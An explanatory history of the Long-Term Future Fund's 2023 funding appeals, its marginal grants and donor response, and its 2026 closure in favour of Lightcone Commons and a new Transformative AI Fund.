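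Parikh chose these from the most promising applications LTFF had turned down, and warned that they were not typical. They showed what a small donation would fund better than a random sample of rejections would have, because the next dollar should go to the best project below the bar. A large donation would soon use up the projects of that quality. Readers also had to trust Parikh's selection, which he made while asking them for money.

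Parikh told readers to give more if they thought these projects were better than their next best option, and less if they did not. To follow that advice, donors needed to know what other organisations were leaving unfunded, and Parikh admitted he did not have a great sense of this. He was seriously considering an investigation of how larger organisations would spend extra money, partly to decide whether LTFF should keep focusing on small projects.

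He also worried a little that the list would discourage promising people from applying. A comment on the August post suggests the worry was reasonable. After reading the post, the commenter, who was interested in software for effective altruism, was somewhat more inclined to think "it's a bad idea to fund me" and to consider earning money to donate instead.

One reader of the November list proposed adding some grants that had narrowly succeeded. Someone on LTFF's side replied that these looked much the same as those on the list, with no sharp drop in quality at the bar. The reader thought that showing this would reassure applicants near the bar, whom it was most important not to discourage. Applicants far below the bar would be wasting their time, and those far above it would probably be confident enough to apply anyway. Another participant replied that most people were poor judges of where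 they stood. A grantmaker added that applicants should not worry about taking up the fund's time, since more applications usually raised the average quality of the grants it made. If quality really did change so little at the bar, applicants could infer very little about a project's merit from a narrow rejection.

*The Grant Decision Boundary* (29 November 2024) described nine cases from the previous six months that LTFF had narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. They ranged from $6,000 for a researcher's weekend work on replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on predicting how AI systems behave. Zhang disguised the cases, as in the earlier lists, and told readers in a footnote to assume that even the proper nouns were fictional. Readers should be able to locate the funding bar more precisely from cases on both sides of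 it than from rejections alone, but Zhang did not reveal which cases had passed. One reader wanted this information and was unsure whether LTFF had rejected them all.

### Smaller offers

The same reader asked whether projects just below the bar would have passed if applicants had requested 10–25% less. A commenter had similarly pointed out in 2023 that an applicant who accepted 80% of the requested salary and did the same work would achieve 25% more per dollar, which might be enough to lift a marginal project over the bar.

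LTFF's side replied in 2023 that the fund made such offers fairly regularly, but that applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive. The fund's stipends were already low compared with what its grantees could earn elsewhere. Zhang had said in the question thread that its normal policy was to pay 70% of what a person would otherwise earn, and a 20% cut would reduce that to 56%. The software engineer on the November list had asked for only half his previous salary, so the same cut would have left him with 40% of it. Some applicants might have accepted, but others would have taken another job, and LTFF would have lost their projects.

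## What donors gave and what became of the fund

Donors responded quickly to the August 2023 appeals. By 13 September, six weeks after the match began, they had given or firmly promised LTFF about $1.1M. Zhang calculated that, with the match, the fund had $3.3M for the next six months, or $550k a month against a monthly target of $1M. He no longer considered LTFF "very funding constrained", but thought it could still use more money well.

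| Donations before matching | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month forecast without an appeal | $700k | $400k |
| Given or promised by 13 September | $1.1M | $500k |
| Given by 21 December | at least $1.75M | about $650k |
| Sought over six months | $2.7M | $1.7M |

In those six weeks LTFF took in more than Parikh had expected in six months. Giving then slowed to roughly $90k a month, slightly below the rate that had prompted the appeal, and the total had reached only $1.28M by mid-November. The slowdown may look worse than it was if some of the money promised in September had not yet arrived. About $470k more came in over the next five weeks, and on 21 December Zhang announced that donors had used up LTFF's match.

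By Christmas, donors and Open Philanthropy had supplied at least $5.25M, about 85% of the $6.2M that Zhang and Parikh wanted. The remaining $950k was slightly less than the $993k LTFF had held in July, which the August calculations left out. If the fund had not already committed this reserve, it had its whole six-month budget.

EAIF did much worse. It had drawn only $1.3M of the $3.5M on offer from Open Philanthropy, and Zhang did not expect it to claim the rest before the deadline at the end of January 2024. He suggested that donors who liked the two funds equally, and preferred both to Open Philanthropy's other grants, should now choose EAIF. The funds had the same matching terms and shared the late-August post, so neither the terms nor the post can explain the difference. LTFF published examples of its marginal grants two months before EAIF did, which may have helped. But LTFF was also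 more popular before the appeal, and donors may have preferred AI safety to community projects.

### How much the posts caused

The jump in donations in August and September is the best evidence that the appeals worked. But the match began with the first of the posts, so nobody can separate the effect of the appeals from the effect of tripling each gift. Zhang also thought that some regular donors had given earlier than usual. One commenter on the late-August appeal set up a recurring donation, then gave $13,300 at once instead after learning how urgent the need was.

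The causes of the December donations are even harder to identify. Zhang had expected substantial year-end giving even without the August posts. Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors, had also recommended LTFF in November, though it had criticisms of the fund and had spent limited time on its research. The posts and the match more clearly affected the timing of donations, since they brought in money by mid-September.

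The appeals may also have drawn some people away from research. A commenter on Parikh's announcement of the match, who worked on AI safety, was leaning towards limiting that work to a few hours and looking for a highly paid job to fund donations. The commenter was alarmed that one person's earnings could plausibly exceed the current budget, and saw this as a sign of poor coordination in the field.

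### The fear of doing harm

LTFF also did not receive a large gift from sapphire, the LessWrong user who feared that AI safety was a front for advancing AI capabilities. With the match, the gift would have brought the fund $900,000 to $1.2M, about a month's spending at the target rate.

Zhang, a fund manager, replied that he could not persuade sapphire that a donation was definitely net positive, because that would not be true. He thought people in the longtermist and rationalist communities had very likely helped cause some of the most harmful advances in AI capabilities of the previous decade. Most of his examples came from outside technical research. For instance, the founders of the AI company DeepMind had been concerned about safety when they started it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had introduced them to their first funder, Peter Thiel. Within technical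 safety work, Zhang mainly suspected reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

Habryka was very worried too. He thought AI safety was unlikely to be a front, but found it more plausible that AI companies and people in the effective altruism network had captured the field and were using it mainly to build their own influence. He tried to counteract this in his own evaluations, but by then he handled only a small minority of LTFF's applications.

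Chan made the best argument for giving. He wrote that LTFF was almost the only funder of independent alignment research, so its shortage of money was probably sending more researchers to the AI company Anthropic. He knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety work. If he was right, not donating could advance AI capabilities more than donating would.

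But another manager thought this was true only while money was so short. If donations brought the funding bar down close to its early-2023 level, LTFF would again pay talented newcomers to build their skills, and the manager expected those grants to carry a greater risk of advancing AI capabilities. Chan's argument therefore became weaker as the appeal raised more money.

A commenter who favoured funding alignment research listed many ways in which a promising grant could backfire. Better safety methods might encourage companies to push capabilities further, or might prevent a minor disaster that would have scared people into acting. But the commenter also argued that if nobody advanced alignment research, capabilities would almost certainly outpace it. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure these effects. Zhang guessed that LTFF was more careful about them than most large longtermist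 funders. He added that a donor with good judgement, good projects to choose from and a single-minded concern about capabilities could probably avoid the danger better by giving directly.

### The bar after September 2023

In their payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the funding bar peaked around September 2023 and then returned to about its early-2023 level, which was 2.5. This fits the table in the August post on marginal grants, where a six-month budget of $5M corresponded to a bar of 2.5. The number and quality of applications also affect the bar, so the agreement could be partly luck. Still, it suggests that Parikh's ranking had given donors a fair idea of what a larger budget would do.

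The $1M a month that LTFF asked donors to support in 2023 was never its normal rate of spending, unless its reported lifetime total omits a lot of private grants. EA Funds reports that LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35M from 2017 to 2026. About $9.1M of this was from the year ending in March 2023, which leaves less than $26M for all the other years. Even if LTFF had spent all of that after March 2023, it would have averaged less than $650k a month until the summer of 2026. The true average must be lower, because the $26M also covers the fund's first five years.

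Money was no longer LTFF's obvious constraint when its managers decided to close it. The fund had about $3.7M left, nearly four times its balance in July 2023.

### The merger and the decision to close

EA Funds separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main organisations, in 2020 and merged back into it in 2025. By mid-August 2026, LTFF's managers had announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund. Parikh explained the decision in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), speaking for himself and warning that other managers might disagree with parts of his account.

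His first reason was that LTFF was no longer so unusual. Few others had made grants for AI safety in 2017, but several funders now ran large programmes for technical research, policy work and people changing careers. Others were asking how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. LTFF's managers regularly advised funds entering the field.

Parikh and his colleagues also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. He still saw the managers' outside jobs as a strength, and he did not think a shortage of evaluation hours was the main obstacle to distributing billions of dollars well. He thought the field had a greater need for people who could notice neglected ideas and act on them. But managers chosen for their skill at other work will often have more valuable things to do than assess small grants, and this had already limited the fund under Bergal.

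The third reason was that many of the grants that most excited Parikh took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for CEA. These grants went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. He found himself narrowing what he would consider to suit CEA's operations. He thought this trade-off was reasonable for CEA, but he did not want to make it himself.

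In 2023, before the merger, Zhang told sapphire that legal or public-relations concerns had already blocked a small number of grants he liked, and that the managers had tried to connect the best of those applicants with other funders. Parikh described the matter as a personal preference that the fund's successor would not inherit. But the successor is also part of CEA and can make the same kinds of grant, so it will face the same legal questions. CEA and EA Funds were working on better procedures for handling those questions.

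The arrival of other funders is the weakest of the three explanations for the closure, because EA Funds launched a replacement the same day and argued that early-stage projects still needed many more funders. The managers' wish to do other things and to work with fewer restrictions more directly explains why they left.

The managers could have handed the LTFF name to a new team. But Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team using the name would have started with a reputation it had not earned. He also believed donors had trusted those people to spend their money, which affected what the managers did with the balance.

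### Lightcone Commons and the remaining money

The managers set aside about three-quarters of the balance, or $2.8M, for existing LTFF applications and other longtermist projects. Most of this was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform from Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. LTFF planned to put about $2M into the first round, which would leave about $800,000 for its usual process. The managers kept final authority over the whole $2.8M.

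On the platform, evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can rank projects too, or choose which evaluators to follow and how closely. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose LTFF has a budget of $2M and would give a project up to $150,000, while another funder has $8M and would give up to $100,000. LTFF pays $20,000 of the first $100,000 and the other funder pays $80,000. LTFF then pays the last $50,000 alone.

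An LTFF donor's money therefore pays for projects that only LTFF's managers want to fund, and on shared projects it leaves the other funders with more to spend elsewhere. The match had raised a similar question for donors in 2023. Funders in the first round included Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of LTFF's managers planned to continue making grants part-time.

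The choice of platform meant that Lightcone, a fund manager's own organisation, would handle much of the fund's last money. Lightcone normally charges funders 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators, or about $100,000 on a contribution of $2M. It waived both fees for LTFF to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the announcement approved, but saw a more important conflict in the choice of grants, because the field is so small that many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. The commenter thought this was unavoidable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

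Kagan had made much the same point about LTFF's social circles three years earlier. The waiver also left Habryka with another interest in LTFF's contribution, which helped his platform start on a large scale. He expected the first round to distribute $15M to $25M, and LTFF's share was roughly a tenth of that. Parikh argued in defence that the managers whom donors had chosen would still judge where the money went, and that they would not have to lower their bar much to spend it. This is a good answer to the worry that strangers would misuse the donations, but it does not address favouritism among friends.

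Applicants who had allowed LTFF to share their proposals did not need to apply again, because the platform had imported nearly all of them. The first round closed on 22 August, and Habryka expected to answer anyone who applied after that by about 22 January 2027. A person who missed the deadline by a day could therefore wait about five months, compared with LTFF's median of 29 days in 2022 and early 2023. Funders can also give individual grantmakers a budget for immediate grants, but Habryka expected few of these in the first round. By mid-November, the platform had decided the first round's grants and reported on what it had funded, as Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* (2026) announced.

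### The Transformative AI Fund

The other quarter of the balance, about $0.9M, went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced LTFF at EA Funds. As with LTFF, anyone can apply at any time. The new fund mostly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, with grants typically below $150,000. At LTFF's lifetime average of about $43,000 a grant, $0.9M would fund about 20 grants. Unlike LTFF, the new fund does not support work on pandemics or nuclear war unless that work also involves AI.

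Its staffing differs clearly from LTFF's. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full-time, and EA Funds was recruiting a full-time grantmaker to join him. Parikh stayed on as an adviser. EA Funds was following the example of its Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent success it attributed mainly to a full-time head and a strong team. Dedicated staff should be able to reply more reliably than LTFF's managers could, but they may not judge projects as well if Parikh is right about the value of people who do the work themselves.

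The new fund's case for donating early resembles LTFF's in 2023, but it expects far more money to arrive later. EA Funds cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to spend on philanthropy. It argued that the field has too few organisations to use such sums, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether someone tries to start one. Early grants could therefore create organisations for later donors to fund. This depends on small grants producing organisations that can grow. EA Funds expects most of these grants to achieve little or nothing, but expects a few large successes to make up for the rest.

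EA Funds also addressed two complaints from donors and applicants about LTFF. It promised quarterly reports explaining selected grants, with the first to appear before the end of 2026. It also made quick replies a priority, but declined to publish a target response time until it was confident of meeting it.
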